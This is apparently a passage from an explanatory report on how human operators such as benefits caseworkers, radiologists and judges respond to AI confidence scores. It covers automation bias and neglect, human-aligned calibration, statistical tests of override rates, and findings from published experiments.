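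Finally, the confident cases may never reach a person. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, describe systems that handle the cases they are confident about and pass the rest to a human. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a similar arrangement would suit their radiologists, with the AI deciding some cases alone and radiologists deciding most of the others without seeing its prediction. If a caseworker sees only scores from 55% to 60%, even Carla's rates would vary only from 43% to 37%. Any confident cases that do reach the caseworker may be unusual, for instance because an applicant complained, and the system may be wrong about them far more often than its scores suggest.

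### Why a higher score can deserve less trust

The benchmark so far assumes that the operator's evidence is independent of the score. If it isn't, even perfectly calibrated scores can mislead the operator. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that the best policy can require a person to trust some higher scores less than lower ones.

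The following numbers are fitted to a small example in their proof. The system recommends approval in every case, with a score of 60%, 69% or 96%. The caseworker already leans weakly, moderately or strongly towards approving. Only six of the nine combinations of score and leaning occur, and they are equally common. Each cell shows the chance that approval is right.

| Caseworker's inclination to approve | Score 60% | Score 69% | Score 96% |
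|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 42% | Does not occur | Does not occur |
| Moderate | 42% | 96% | Does not occur |
| Strong | 96% | 42% | 96% |

The scores are perfectly calibrated, since the average of each column equals its score. The caseworker's inclination to approve is also informative, because approval is right more often when that inclination is stronger. Yet a caseworker strongly inclined to approve should accept at a score of 60%, override at 69% and accept again at 96%.

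Such a pattern could arise if coached applicants tend to submit a polished employer's letter, which raises the score, and also to interview well, which impresses the caseworker. Either sign alone is reassuring, but together they suggest coaching. The caseworker therefore needs to know the system's accuracy at 69% for applicants who interviewed well, not its average accuracy at 69% for all applicants.

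Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a person "rational" if, other things being equal, a higher score never makes that person less willing to approve. No one who is rational in this sense can follow the best policy in this example. A manager who saw the caseworker's inclinations might think a caseworker following that policy was confused. But an ordinary log doesn't record inclinations, and there the policy's override rates still fall as the score rises, from 67% to 50% to zero.

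The proposed remedy is to make the scores human-aligned, so that the chance that approval is right can fall only if the score or the person's own confidence falls. One way is to calibrate the system separately for cases where people lean weakly, moderately and strongly towards an answer. Corvelo Benz and colleagues show in the 2026 paper that, under perfect alignment, the best policy again has a single cut-off score for each level of the person's own confidence. The organisation would need to record initial judgments to do any of this.

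Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested the idea with a card game. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile, and could revise the guess after seeing the AI's probability that the card was red. Three groups used the same perfectly calibrated AI, and the researchers varied alignment by choosing which cards to show. In the least aligned group, participants tended to see extra red cards when the pile held fewer reds than the AI's probability implied, and extra black cards when it held more.

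When participants' first guess was not the best one, those in the two better-aligned groups ended up with the best guess more often, by at least 15 percentage points. Recalibrating the AI for the least aligned group improved final guesses by only about two points. The experiment supports the idea that alignment matters, but it doesn't show how much misalignment operators face at work, because the researchers built the misalignment into the game.

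### The Bayesian benchmark in radiology

Agarwal and colleagues measured how far professionals depart from the Bayesian benchmark on real cases. They had 227 radiologists judge chest X-rays from 324 past patients with the AI's probabilities of disease, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. Most of the conditions had no definitive test, so the researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched the averaged judgment of five chest specialists.

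Some radiologists judged the same patient with and without the AI, which made it possible to estimate how they combined its prediction with their own view. The model is an extension of Bayes' rule:

log odds of disease, with AI = b × log likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction + d × log odds of disease, without AI

Here d is a weight and is unrelated to d'. A Bayesian has b = d = 1, and counts only what the AI's prediction adds to the radiologist's own reading. Agarwal and colleagues say that a person shows automation bias if b is larger than d and "automation neglect" if b is smaller. Their definition of automation bias is narrower than Mosier and Skitka's, because it covers the weight a person gives the prediction but not whether they searched for evidence.

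In the model that fitted best, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so on average the radiologists showed automation neglect. At that value of b, a prediction that should count as 19 to 1 evidence counts as only about 2 to 1. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. This second mistake can push a judgment in the wrong direction, because a prediction that suggests disease by itself may be evidence against it when combined with the radiologist's reading.

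The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet showing them its predictions didn't improve their accuracy on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports automation neglect in another experiment on AI advice, while other experiments have found that people follow confident advice too readily.

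Automation neglect flattens the slope of override rate against confidence, because an operator who gives the score too little weight will override too many confident recommendations, as Dan does. A manager who sees that flat slope in a log might suspect automation bias, when the fault is close to the opposite. Individuals also differ widely from the average. About 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI, and the estimated weights varied from one radiologist to another, so a benchmark fitted to a whole team may describe few of its members.

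### Error discrimination within a confidence band

An operator who studies cases and one who reacts only to scores can produce the same slope of override rate against confidence. A sharper measure is error discrimination within a confidence band, which is how much more often the operator overrides wrong recommendations than correct ones among cases with similar scores. Because those scores are nearly the same, the operator can't use them to choose which recommendations to override.

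Calculating error discrimination over all cases together doesn't solve the problem. Eva has never opened a file, and she scores zero within each confidence band. But she overrides 400 of the 450 wrong recommendations and 600 of the 1,550 right ones, which gives her 50 points overall, more than Dan's 41.

The bands also have to be narrow. In a band from 90% to 99%, an operator who rejects everything below 92% will show some error discrimination without examining any case, because errors are more common at the lower end. Other information on the screen can have the same effect. If the system makes more mistakes on self-employed applicants, an operator who has learned this can catch more errors by overriding those cases without checking them.

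In the radiology experiment, Agarwal and colleagues made a version of this comparison by dividing the AI's predictions into five ranges. Within each range, radiologists working without the AI gave higher probabilities of disease to patients who had it than to those who didn't, so they had information that the AI's score didn't capture. The child-welfare study also compared screeners who saw similar displayed scores, some of which were too low.

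Even within a band, error discrimination depends on the operator's threshold for overriding as well as their ability. Carla's falls from 53 points at 60% confidence to 11 at 95%, although she reads the files equally well at both scores, because she demands more evidence before overturning a confident recommendation. Dan's figure at 95% is much higher, at 41 points, yet he makes more wrong decisions there than Carla does. A low figure in a high-confidence band therefore does not prove inattention. A figure near zero in a low-confidence band is harder to excuse if the file contains useful evidence.

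Signal detection theory can separate an operator's ability to spot wrong recommendations from their threshold for overriding. The measure of ability, d', is the difference between the two override rates after each is converted to a position on the normal curve. Carla's d' is 1.5 in both bands. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, use the theory to model how well job candidates check AI work. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) also distinguishes between telling good advice from bad and a general tendency to accept advice. It finds that accepting more readily helps when the AI is more accurate than the person. Estimating d' is hard for confident recommendations because the estimate relies on a handful of errors and assumes that the evidence follows normal curves.

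Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, measure the two failings by how much each worsens the person's results. They take cases where the person's initial judgment differs from the AI's recommendation, and compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who follows the AI equally often but always in the best cases to do so. The "discrimination loss" is the gap between the person's results and the ideal decision-maker's. The "reliance loss" is what the ideal decision-maker still loses by following the AI too often or too rarely.

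Ben's results show why the distinction is useful. He makes 100 overrides in 2,000 cases, and about 22 of them correct errors. Someone with Carla's evidence could correct more than 90 errors with the same number of overrides, and Ben's discrimination loss comes from this difference.

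## How is the difference in override rates calculated and tested?

Before comparing override rates, an analyst has to decide which rows of the log count as overrides. A refusal that the caseworker changes to an approval clearly counts. Edited letters, cases sent to a supervisor and cases still open at the end of the month are less clear, and how the analyst classifies them can create or hide a trend in override rates across confidence levels.

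### Counting overrides

An edit is an override only if it changes the system's decision. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* suggests counting overrides separately from edits that change only the wording, because the two call for different repairs. When staff mostly reword the system's drafts, its decisions are right and only their expression needs fixing, but when staff mostly replace its decisions, its judgement needs fixing.

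Lenders also separate overrides by direction. The Open Risk Manual defines a high-side override as rejecting an applicant the system would accept, and a low-side override as accepting one it would reject. The San Francisco Fed's *Overrides and Second Review Process* lists counteroffers and second reviews separately from overrides. A benefits office could likewise give partial awards and second opinions their own codes.

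Escalations should be recorded separately from acceptances and overrides. Suppose a caseworker overrides 5% of recommendations in both the low and high confidence bands, and escalates 12% of the low-confidence cases and 1% of the high-confidence ones. If the analyst counts escalations as acceptances, the override rates are equal. If the analyst counts them as overrides, the rates are 17% in the low band and 6% in the high band. Reporting both versions is safest.

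If caseworkers leave doubtful cases until last, excluding open cases (those without a final decision) removes many that would have ended in an override. The analyst can set a period, such as 30 days, and report the share of cases in each confidence band that are still undecided when it ends.

The override rate also depends on the denominator. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed images of the ear, saw the AI's diagnosis and then gave a final answer. They rejected the AI's diagnosis in 104 of the 499 assessments where their first answer had differed from it, or 20.8%. In another 33 assessments, they first agreed with a correct AI diagnosis but then switched to a wrong one, which is also an override. At least 137 of all 1,300 assessments were therefore overrides, or 10.5%.

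### Checking the scores

The analysis should use the score displayed when the operator decided. In the child-welfare study, De-Arteaga and colleagues had the faulty scores that screeners saw but could not reproduce the fault to work out what scores it would have displayed in earlier months. An office that plans to recalculate old scores may have the same problem. The record format in *Override and Escalation Logs*, a compliance guide, covers the operator, recommendation, decision, reason and outcome but has no field for the displayed score or the model version.

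Some systems also produce more than one possible measure of confidence. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) tests an interface that returns a confidence value separately from the probabilities of its options, so the analyst has to know which of these the operator saw.

It is also worth checking that a person made the overrides. Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics*, report override rates of 99.3% for diagnoses with 70–79% confidence, 48.1% for 80–89% and 1.7% for 90–99%. These look like clinicians responding strongly to confidence. But a formula made the decisions, using old hospital records, and the confidence score was one of its main ingredients, so the slope was built in. (The paper prints 390 overrides out of 2,298 for the top band, which would be 17%. Its totals imply 40, which does give 1.7%.)

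The next step is to check calibration on cases whose right answers the office has since learned. FDIC (2024), a US bank regulator, describes a credit score at which an industry chart predicts one bad account in 20 but the bank finds five in 20. Smaller gaps are often due to chance. Of 200 recommendations scored at 95%, about 10 should be wrong, but chance could easily produce anywhere from 4 to 16.

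A calibrated confidence score can still be useless for telling cases apart. If a system is right 85% of the time and scores every case between 84% and 86%, its scores are accurate but give operators no reason to treat any case differently. In the moderation benchmark, one model's confidence values scored well on a standard measure of probability accuracy but separated right decisions from wrong ones poorly.

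### Comparing two bands

With those checks done, the simplest comparison uses two bands. Farid, another caseworker in the benefits office, overrides 14 of 200 recommendations scored near 60% and eight of 200 scored near 95%. His rates are 7% and 4%, with 95% confidence intervals of 4.2% to 11.4% and 2.0% to 7.7%. An approximate interval for the difference is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

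where p₁ and p₂ are the two override rates and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of cases. This gives 3 points, with an interval from −1.5 to 7.5. Because the interval includes zero, the difference is not statistically significant at the 5% level.

There are too few cases to tell whether Farid ignores the confidence score. His data fit someone who ignores it, but they also fit someone who overrides uncertain recommendations 7 percentage points more often than confident ones, so it would be a mistake to report that his override rates are equal.

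Power is the chance that a test will detect a difference of a given size. For 80% power at 5% significance, the number of cases needed in each band is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/(p₁ − p₂)²

The analyst needs about 550 cases in each band to tell an override rate of 4% from one of 8%. With 200 in each band, the test would miss that difference about 60% of the time. Adding cases to only one band helps a little. Even with 2,000 cases in the confident band, the analyst would need about 400 in the uncertain band.

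### Showing that two rates are equal

To claim that the rates are practically equal, the analyst needs an equivalence test. The analyst first sets a margin, the smallest difference that would matter. The standard procedure then uses two one-sided tests to rule out differences above the margin and below minus the margin. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains that at 5% significance this means checking whether the 90% confidence interval, rather than the usual 95% one, lies entirely within the margin.

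For an operator who, like Dan, ignores the score, the gap between override rates at 60% and 95% confidence is 0.35 times the operator's error discrimination. An office that considers error discrimination below 10 points too small to be useful could therefore set a margin of 3.5 points.

Farid's 90% interval runs from −0.7 to 6.7 points, so the office can't conclude either that his rates differ or that they are practically equal. His colleague Gita has 1,000 cases in each band and overrides 5.2% and 4.6% of them. Her 90% interval runs from −1.0 to 2.2 points, which is inside the margin, so the office can say her rates are practically equal. It would still have to rule out other reasons for equal rates before suspecting her of automation bias.

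Showing that two override rates are equivalent takes a lot of data. If the true rate is 5% in both bands, an 80% chance of showing equivalence requires about 660 cases per band for a margin of 3.5 percentage points, and about 2,000 for a margin of 2 points. The same difficulty arose when *Replication of "null results"* (2023) applied equivalence tests to data from a cancer-biology replication project, and 11 studies showed neither the presence nor the absence of an effect.

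The office should set the margin before anyone looks at the results, since an analyst who picks it afterwards can usually find one that gives the desired answer. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) develops methods for margins chosen late, but the ordinary test assumes the margin was set in advance.

In a very large log, a difference in override rates can be statistically significant but too small to matter. With 20,000 cases in each confidence band, rates of 5.0% and 4.5% differ significantly but are also equivalent within a margin of 3.5 percentage points. The operator probably responds to the confidence score, but only slightly.

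### Estimating the slope

Two bands waste information, because they treat scores of 56% and 69% alike and leave out everything in the middle. A logistic regression uses every case:

log odds of override = a + β × ln(c/(1 − c)) + operator effect + case controls

Here c is the displayed confidence score, a is a constant, and the operator effect accounts for some people overriding more than others at every score. The log odds of c are a better scale than the percentage because they reflect how much the odds of being right change. A move from 89% to 99% raises those odds from about 8 to 99, while a move from 60% to 70% raises them only from 1.5 to 2.3. A score of exactly 100% has infinite log odds, so the analyst has to cap it, for example at 99.9%.

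The coefficient β is the confidence-override slope on this scale. It should be negative, because careful operators override confident recommendations less often. A dashboard that relates confidence to acceptance will show a positive slope for the same behaviour.

Suppose β is −0.5. For the same operator and otherwise similar cases, doubling the odds that the recommendation is right multiplies the odds of an override by about 0.71. An operator who overrides 12% of recommendations at 60% confidence should then override about 3.7% at 95% confidence. If the 95% interval for β runs from −0.8 to −0.2, the override rate at 95% confidence could be from about 1.8% to 7.5%. Managers can use these percentages more easily than the coefficient.

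*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 trials in which participants' first answers differed from the AI's. Each one-step increase in participants' confidence in their own answer, on a five-point scale, multiplied the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 0.58. The four steps from the bottom of the scale to the top multiply the odds by about 0.11, which would lower the adoption rate from 81.8% at the bottom to about 34% at the top. The observed rate at the top was 35.9%, so a constant effect per step describes the two ends of the scale well.

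Case controls should include whatever affects both the confidence score and the chance of an override, such as the type of claim and whether the system recommended approval or refusal. The recommendation matters because staff may resist harsh ones, as the title of *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) suggests. If they do, and the system scores its refusals highly, the overall slope of override rate against confidence will be flatter than the slope for approvals or refusals alone.

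Adding a control for whether the recommendation was right makes β test whether the operator responds to the score itself. Without the control, β is about −1.6 for Carla, who uses both the file and the score, and about −0.5 for Dan, who reads only the file. Dan's slope is negative only because more recommendations are wrong at low scores, so the control brings it to zero, while Carla's stays negative. The control is possible only where the office knows the right answers.

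Ordinary regression also treats the cases as independent. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models judges who defer to an algorithm only while the error rate they have seen stays below a limit. If operators behave like this, several algorithm errors in one morning can produce a run of overrides, and the usual confidence intervals will be too narrow. The analyst can allow for such runs by resampling whole days or weeks instead of single cases to calculate the intervals.

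### The pooling error

Leaving out the operator effect can produce a slope that no operator has. Suppose operator X overrides 20% of recommendations in both confidence bands and mostly gets uncertain cases, perhaps because the office sends difficult claims to experienced staff. Operator Y overrides 2% in both bands and mostly gets confident cases. Pooling their cases gives a higher override rate for uncertain cases, although neither operator's rate changes with confidence.

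| | Low-confidence cases | Overrides | High-confidence cases | Overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator X | 900 | 180 (20%) | 100 | 20 (20%) |
| Operator Y | 100 | 2 (2%) | 900 | 18 (2%) |
| Both together | 1,000 | 182 (18.2%) | 1,000 | 38 (3.8%) |

The combined rates make the team appear to pay close attention to confidence, though neither operator's override rate changes with it. Swapping the two caseloads would make the team appear to override confident recommendations more often than less confident ones. Pooling operators with different caseloads can also hide real changes in their override rates as confidence varies.

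This is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in combined data differs from the trends within its groups. Lerman (2017), in *Computational Social Scientist Beware*, shows how it led to wrong conclusions in several studies of online behaviour. *Machine-assisted quantitizing designs* (2023) demonstrates the remedy with artificial data on students. Age seemed to predict the students' opinions, with a p-value below 0.0001. This means that a pattern this strong would almost never arise by chance if age had no effect. The p-value rose to 0.28 once the model allowed for differences between schools.

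An operator effect removes only stable differences between operators. *The Impact of Unmeasured Within- and Between-Cluster Confounding* (2020) distinguishes differences between groups from differences within each group. If a caseworker gets the uncertain cases late in the day and overrides less when tired, the estimated slope of override rate against confidence will be wrong, even if that caseworker is analysed separately. Controlling for the time of day would help.

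### Operators with few overrides

Many operators override too rarely for a regression of their own. If someone has made three overrides, all at low confidence, the best-fitting slope may be infinitely steep. A hierarchical model estimates all the operators together, on the assumption that their slopes vary around a team average. In a simple version, each operator's estimate is

w × own slope + (1 − w) × team average, where w = τ²/(τ² + s²)

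Here τ is the standard deviation of true slopes between operators, and s is the standard error of the operator's own slope. The less certain an operator's own slope is, the closer the estimate moves to the team average.

Suppose the team's average slope is −0.8 and τ is 0.4. Two caseworkers each have a slope of 0.2 in their own data, which looks worrying. The first has few overrides and a standard error of 0.8, so w is 0.2 and the combined estimate is −0.6. The second has a standard error of 0.2, so w is 0.8 and the combined estimate is 0. The office has reason to look into the second caseworker's decisions. The first caseworker's estimate looks normal, but it comes mostly from the team average, so it doesn't rule out a problem.

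Medical researchers use similar models. The protocol for *Artificial intelligence (AI) for paediatric fracture detection* specifies a multilevel regression with a separate baseline for each reader, and includes a plan to use the model to give readers their individual results. *What's the Difference?* (2026), an experiment on self-diagnosis with 81 participants, also gives each case its own baseline, because some cases are more likely to make people change their minds, whoever sees them. Estimating a baseline for each case requires several people to judge the same case. In an office where each claim goes to one caseworker, the analyst would need a sample of claims that two or more people decide independently.

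### Testing many operators

Testing 20 operators separately at 5% significance gives a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one false positive, if the tests are independent and there are no real effects. In a test for a slope, a false positive means concluding that an operator responds to confidence when they don't, while in an equivalence test it means concluding that an operator's override rates are equal when they aren't.

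The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false positives among the results an analyst reports. For 20 operators, it ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.0025, the second with 0.005, the third with 0.0075 and so on up to 0.05. It then treats as significant every result up to the last one within its limit. If the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012 and 0.03 and the rest are above 0.05, only the first two pass, although all four would be significant if tested alone.

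Checking a dashboard every week and acting on the first significant result also raises the false-positive rate. In a simulation in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, testing accumulating data 100 times raised the rate from 5% to 37.6%. The office can avoid this by fixing the review dates in advance and using stricter significance thresholds at the early reviews.

### Narrow score ranges and model updates

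A slope is hard to estimate if the confidence scores barely vary. *DevPiolt* (2025), which describes a system that suggests actions for smart-home devices, reports that users rejected low-confidence suggestions significantly more often. Its developers then decided to show only suggestions above a confidence threshold. That probably spares users some bad suggestions, but it removes the cases that would best show whether users respond to confidence. CHAP's example review policy instead limits the data at high confidence, with full review below 70%, spot checks up to 85%, and few or no reviews above that.

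On the log-odds scale, the range from 90% to 95% is less than a third as wide as the range from 60% to 95%. Estimating β equally precisely from the narrower range would take 11 to 12 times as many cases, if the override rate and the shape of the score distribution were similar. Sending operators a random sample of the cases that the system normally handles alone would widen the range.

Model updates can recreate the pooling error. If staff distrusted an old version that gave many low scores but trust a new one that gives high scores, combining the two periods produces a negative slope even if nobody looks at individual scores. The regression therefore needs a separate baseline for each version, and the analyst should check calibration again after an update. The FDIC notes that override rates may rise after a bank changes its scoring system, until staff gain confidence in the new one, so it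 makes sense to analyse the first weeks separately.

### Outcomes known only for some decisions

Measuring calibration and error discrimination requires knowing which recommendations were right, but the decision itself often determines whether anyone finds out. This is called the selective labels problem. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) gives the example of lending, where a bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan. Similarly, the benefits office may discover at an audit that it wrongly approved a claim, but it seldom learns that it wrongly refused one.

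Suppose the system recommends approving 1,000 claims, each with a calibrated score of 90%, so 100 of the recommendations are wrong. The caseworker refuses 60 of the 100 invalid claims and 20 of the 900 valid ones. An audit of the 920 approved claims finds 40 that should have been refused, so the system appears to be right 95.7% of the time. The better the caseworker is at catching errors, the more the scores seem to understate the system's accuracy.

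The audit also can't show how well the caseworker tells wrong recommendations from correct ones. The caseworker caught 80 of 120 errors if all 80 overrides corrected errors, and none of 40 if all the overrides were mistakes, so error discrimination could be anything from about −8 to 67 points.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives ranges of this kind for a related problem and gives two assumptions that would narrow them to a single estimate. Among cases that look the same in the records, the decision must be unrelated to the right answer, and every kind of case must have some chance of each decision. A good caseworker breaks the first assumption by refusing claims based on evidence that isn't in the records. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue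 that standard corrections for biased samples often fail even when staff use no such evidence. For example, if staff refuse every claim of a certain type, there are no approved claims of that type to represent the refused ones.

Collecting some of the missing outcomes is more reliable. FICO's *Model Management Best Practices* suggests that a lender with many high-side overrides approve a small portion of them and track how the borrowers perform. The benefits office could have a second caseworker investigate a random sample of refusals from scratch.

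Another remedy is to show the recommendation in only some cases, chosen at random. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment of this kind at bail hearings in Wisconsin, where a judge either required a cash deposit or released people without one. Nobody can observe how a person who had to post bail would have behaved without that condition. But random assignment makes the number of people who would offend if released without a deposit, N, about the same in the cases with a recommendation as in those without.

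In a hypothetical example, two groups of 1,000 people each include N who would offend if released. Without recommendations, the judge releases 700 people from one group, and 100 of them offend. The other 300 include N − 100 who would have offended, so the judge required bail unnecessarily for 400 − N. With recommendations, the judge releases 750 people from the second group and again 100 offend, so the judge required bail unnecessarily for 350 − N. The recommendations prevented 50 unnecessary bail decisions, whatever N is.

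In the real trial, the judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30.1% of cases when the recommendation was hidden and 24.5% when it was shown. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the recommendations did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions.

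## How do people respond to displayed confidence in experiments?

In most experiments, people accept a recommendation more readily when the system displays high confidence in it. But the effect is often small and rarely makes their final decisions more accurate. Its size also varies too much between experiments for an organisation to treat any published estimate as normal for its own staff.

### An early test with income predictions

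In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each person, such as age and occupation. They gained 5 cents for a right answer and lost 2 cents for a wrong one.

A model trained on the same data helped the participants. Only some of them saw its confidence, worded as how many times out of ten it was correct on similar people. Some saw its prediction before deciding, while others had to choose whether to hand the case over to the model without seeing its prediction. The model was right about 84% of the time, and its confidence matched its accuracy well.

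Earlier experiments often used tasks at which the AI was far better than people. In a deception-detection experiment cited by Zhang and colleagues, the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%, so anything that made people follow the AI more would improve their results. Zhang and colleagues designed their task so that people and the model would perform about equally well, and people would benefit only if they followed the model in the right cases.

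Participants relied on the model more when its confidence was higher, even when they couldn't see its prediction. But their accuracy didn't improve. When there are only two possible answers, an override helps only if the model was wrong. If a low confidence score prompts 20 extra overrides and 10 of them correct errors, the other 10 create errors and accuracy stays the same.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that people may need knowledge the model lacks before a confidence score can improve joint decisions. Their participants had little such knowledge, because they saw nearly the same facts as the model. For half the participants, the researchers withheld marital status from the model and told the participants they had this extra information. Yet the model was still right 83% of the time without it, so knowing it can't have given people much of an advantage. With nine people in each of the eight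 groups, the experiment could also have missed a modest gain.

### Override rates for calibrated labels

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) describes an experiment with uninhabited vehicles in enough detail to work out override rates. In the experiment, 131 students chose between two vehicles for each of 200 missions, weighing travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. An automated aid recommended one of the two and was right 75% of the time. Students had 25 seconds to decide, and after each mission they learned whether they and the aid had been right.

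For 67 of the students, the aid also showed whether its confidence was "somewhat" or "high". These students learned in training that the labels meant a 60% or 90% chance of being right. The labels were perfectly calibrated, as 30 of every 50 "somewhat" confident recommendations were right and 45 of every 50 "highly" confident ones were.

| | Somewhat confident (60%) | Highly confident (90%) |
|---|---|---|
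| Wrong recommendations overridden | 74% | 64% |
| Right recommendations overridden | 13% | 9% |
| Override rate | About 37% | About 15% |
| Error discrimination | 61 points | 55 points |

(A mission on which time ran out counted as a wrong answer, so a few of these overrides may be missed deadlines.)

Most of the gap of about 23 points between the override rates would have appeared without the labels, so it exaggerates how much attention the students paid to them. The 64 students who saw no labels overrode 73% of wrong recommendations and 12% of right ones. The researchers had assigned the labels at random among the right recommendations and among the wrong ones, in the proportions above, so the less certain recommendations were more often wrong. Like Dan, who never looked at the score, students without labels should therefore have overridden more of the less certain recommendations (about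 36%) than of the more certain ones (about 18%). The labels added only about five points to that 18-point difference.

Signal detection theory suggests that the labels should have had a larger effect. Tatasciore and colleagues measured how far students leaned towards accepting advice, on a scale where zero is neutral and negative values favour acceptance. If accepting wrong advice is as bad as rejecting correct advice, the best values for someone with the students' ability to spot errors are about −0.2 at 60% confidence and −1.2 at 90%. The students averaged −0.23 and −0.53, so they treated uncertain advice about right but were too ready to reject confident advice. The −0.53 is a rough estimate because each student saw only ten wrong recommendations labelled "highly" confident.

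On the highly confident missions, students chose correctly about 88% of the time, slightly less often than if they had accepted every recommendation. On the less certain missions they were right about 82% of the time, compared with 60% if they had accepted every recommendation. Nearly all the benefit of their review came from these less certain missions, with or without labels. Overall, the labels made no significant difference to accuracy, speed, workload or trust. But showing students how the aid had made its calculations raised their acceptance of correct recommendations from 86% to 91%, and the labels did little to change that effect.

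Other ways of displaying confidence have had mixed results. Tatasciore and colleagues describe experiments by Bartlett and McCarley in which people used an automated aid to judge whether an image contained more blue or orange dots. The aid displayed its confidence as a numerical rating, a likelihood ratio or a percentage, and none of these formats improved how well people used it. In an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft saw a graph of the system's changing confidence. They were less prone to automation bias than pilots who knew only the system's overall reliability, but many said they always rejected low-confidence advice, even though some of it was right. A pilot who did this would have a steep slope without having checked the advice.

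### Percentages on medical images and puzzles

In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) tested 28 US healthcare professionals, most of them radiologists, on ultrasound images of breast tissue. The clinicians first diagnosed images without AI, then with the AI's diagnosis, and then with its probabilities as well. In two further stages, the AI also marked where the tumour might be. Each stage had ten images, and the AI was correct about 81% of the time.

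When the AI's highest probability was below 90%, clinicians' agreement with it was 0.19 points lower on a five-point scale than for images shown without a probability. Their trust was 0.16 points lower, and they took longer to decide. At 90% or above, agreement and trust were each about 0.1 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

This pattern suggests that low scores make clinicians more cautious, but the design doesn't rule out other explanations. Every clinician saw the images without probabilities before the images with them. The scores also came from a real model, which probably gives lower scores to images that are hard to read. Clinicians might hesitate over those images even without seeing a score.

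Rezaeian and colleagues also report that high scores reduced diagnostic accuracy, which they attribute to over-reliance, but their figures make this hard to accept. They list a fall of 1.5 percentage points at high scores as significant and a fall of 8.7 points at low scores as far from significant. For both to be true, the second estimate would have to be about 30 times less precise than the first, so a misprint seems likely.

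In a larger experiment, 220 physicians read chest X-rays with simulated AI advice, and researchers drew the displayed confidence at random between 65% and 94%. The score had no significant effect on how useful physicians found the advice or how sure they were of their own diagnosis. Because it was random, ignoring it would not have made them less accurate. When the advice was correct, a box marking the suspicious area improved accuracy more than a comparison with a typical image of the disease, but only at low displayed confidence for radiologists and only at high displayed confidence for other physicians. The boxes were also more precise at high confidence, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the score from the effect of a more precise box.

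In interviews for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, radiologists said the confidence level was one of the most important things to display, along with a heatmap of suspicious areas. But they differed in how much weight they gave the confidence level, and one cared mainly about the heatmap. A radiologist like this might examine every image closely but respond little to the confidence level.

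*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* tested whether people did better when they saw the AI's probability for every possible answer instead of its answer alone. Each format had 20 participants, and the AI was right on six of every ten questions. On questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance test, people who saw probabilities chose the AI's answer less often when it was right (55.0% compared with 62.5%) and corrected it more often when it was wrong (35.0% compared with 27.5%), so overall accuracy was similar, at 47.0% with probabilities and 48.5% without. The probabilities seem to have made people more sceptical of the AI in general, although differences this small could be due to chance.

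On visual puzzles, people who saw the AI's probabilities were right 60.5% of the time, which was not significantly better than people who saw only its answer. A rule that accepted the AI's answer when its two highest probabilities were far apart, and otherwise kept the person's answer, would have been right 69.5% of the time. The probabilities therefore contained useful information that people had failed to use. Because the researchers devised the rule after the experiment, it might do less well on new puzzles.

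### How well tested the adviser is

In the aircraft experiment by Kahn and colleagues, "confidence" referred to how much testing the adviser had been through. Respondents in the high-confidence condition read that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training", while those in the low-confidence condition read that its testing was still under way. Neither group learned how sure the adviser was about a particular aircraft.

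The experiment compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, who had also attended university and were 25 or younger. Each person identified ten aircraft and, for most of them, could change the answer after hearing from an AI or a human analyst. Cadets switched in 8.5% of high-confidence conditions and 4.6% of low-confidence ones, a statistically significant difference, while the public switched in 11.7% and 11.4% respectively.

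If we treat the tasks as independent, the 90% confidence interval for the difference between the public's two switching rates runs from about −1.0 to 1.6 points. With a margin of 2 points, the rates are practically equal, though the true interval is wider because each person contributed several answers. The result doesn't hold for the public in general, because these 702 people came from a sample of 9,000 adults who were, as a whole, significantly more likely to switch in the high-confidence condition.

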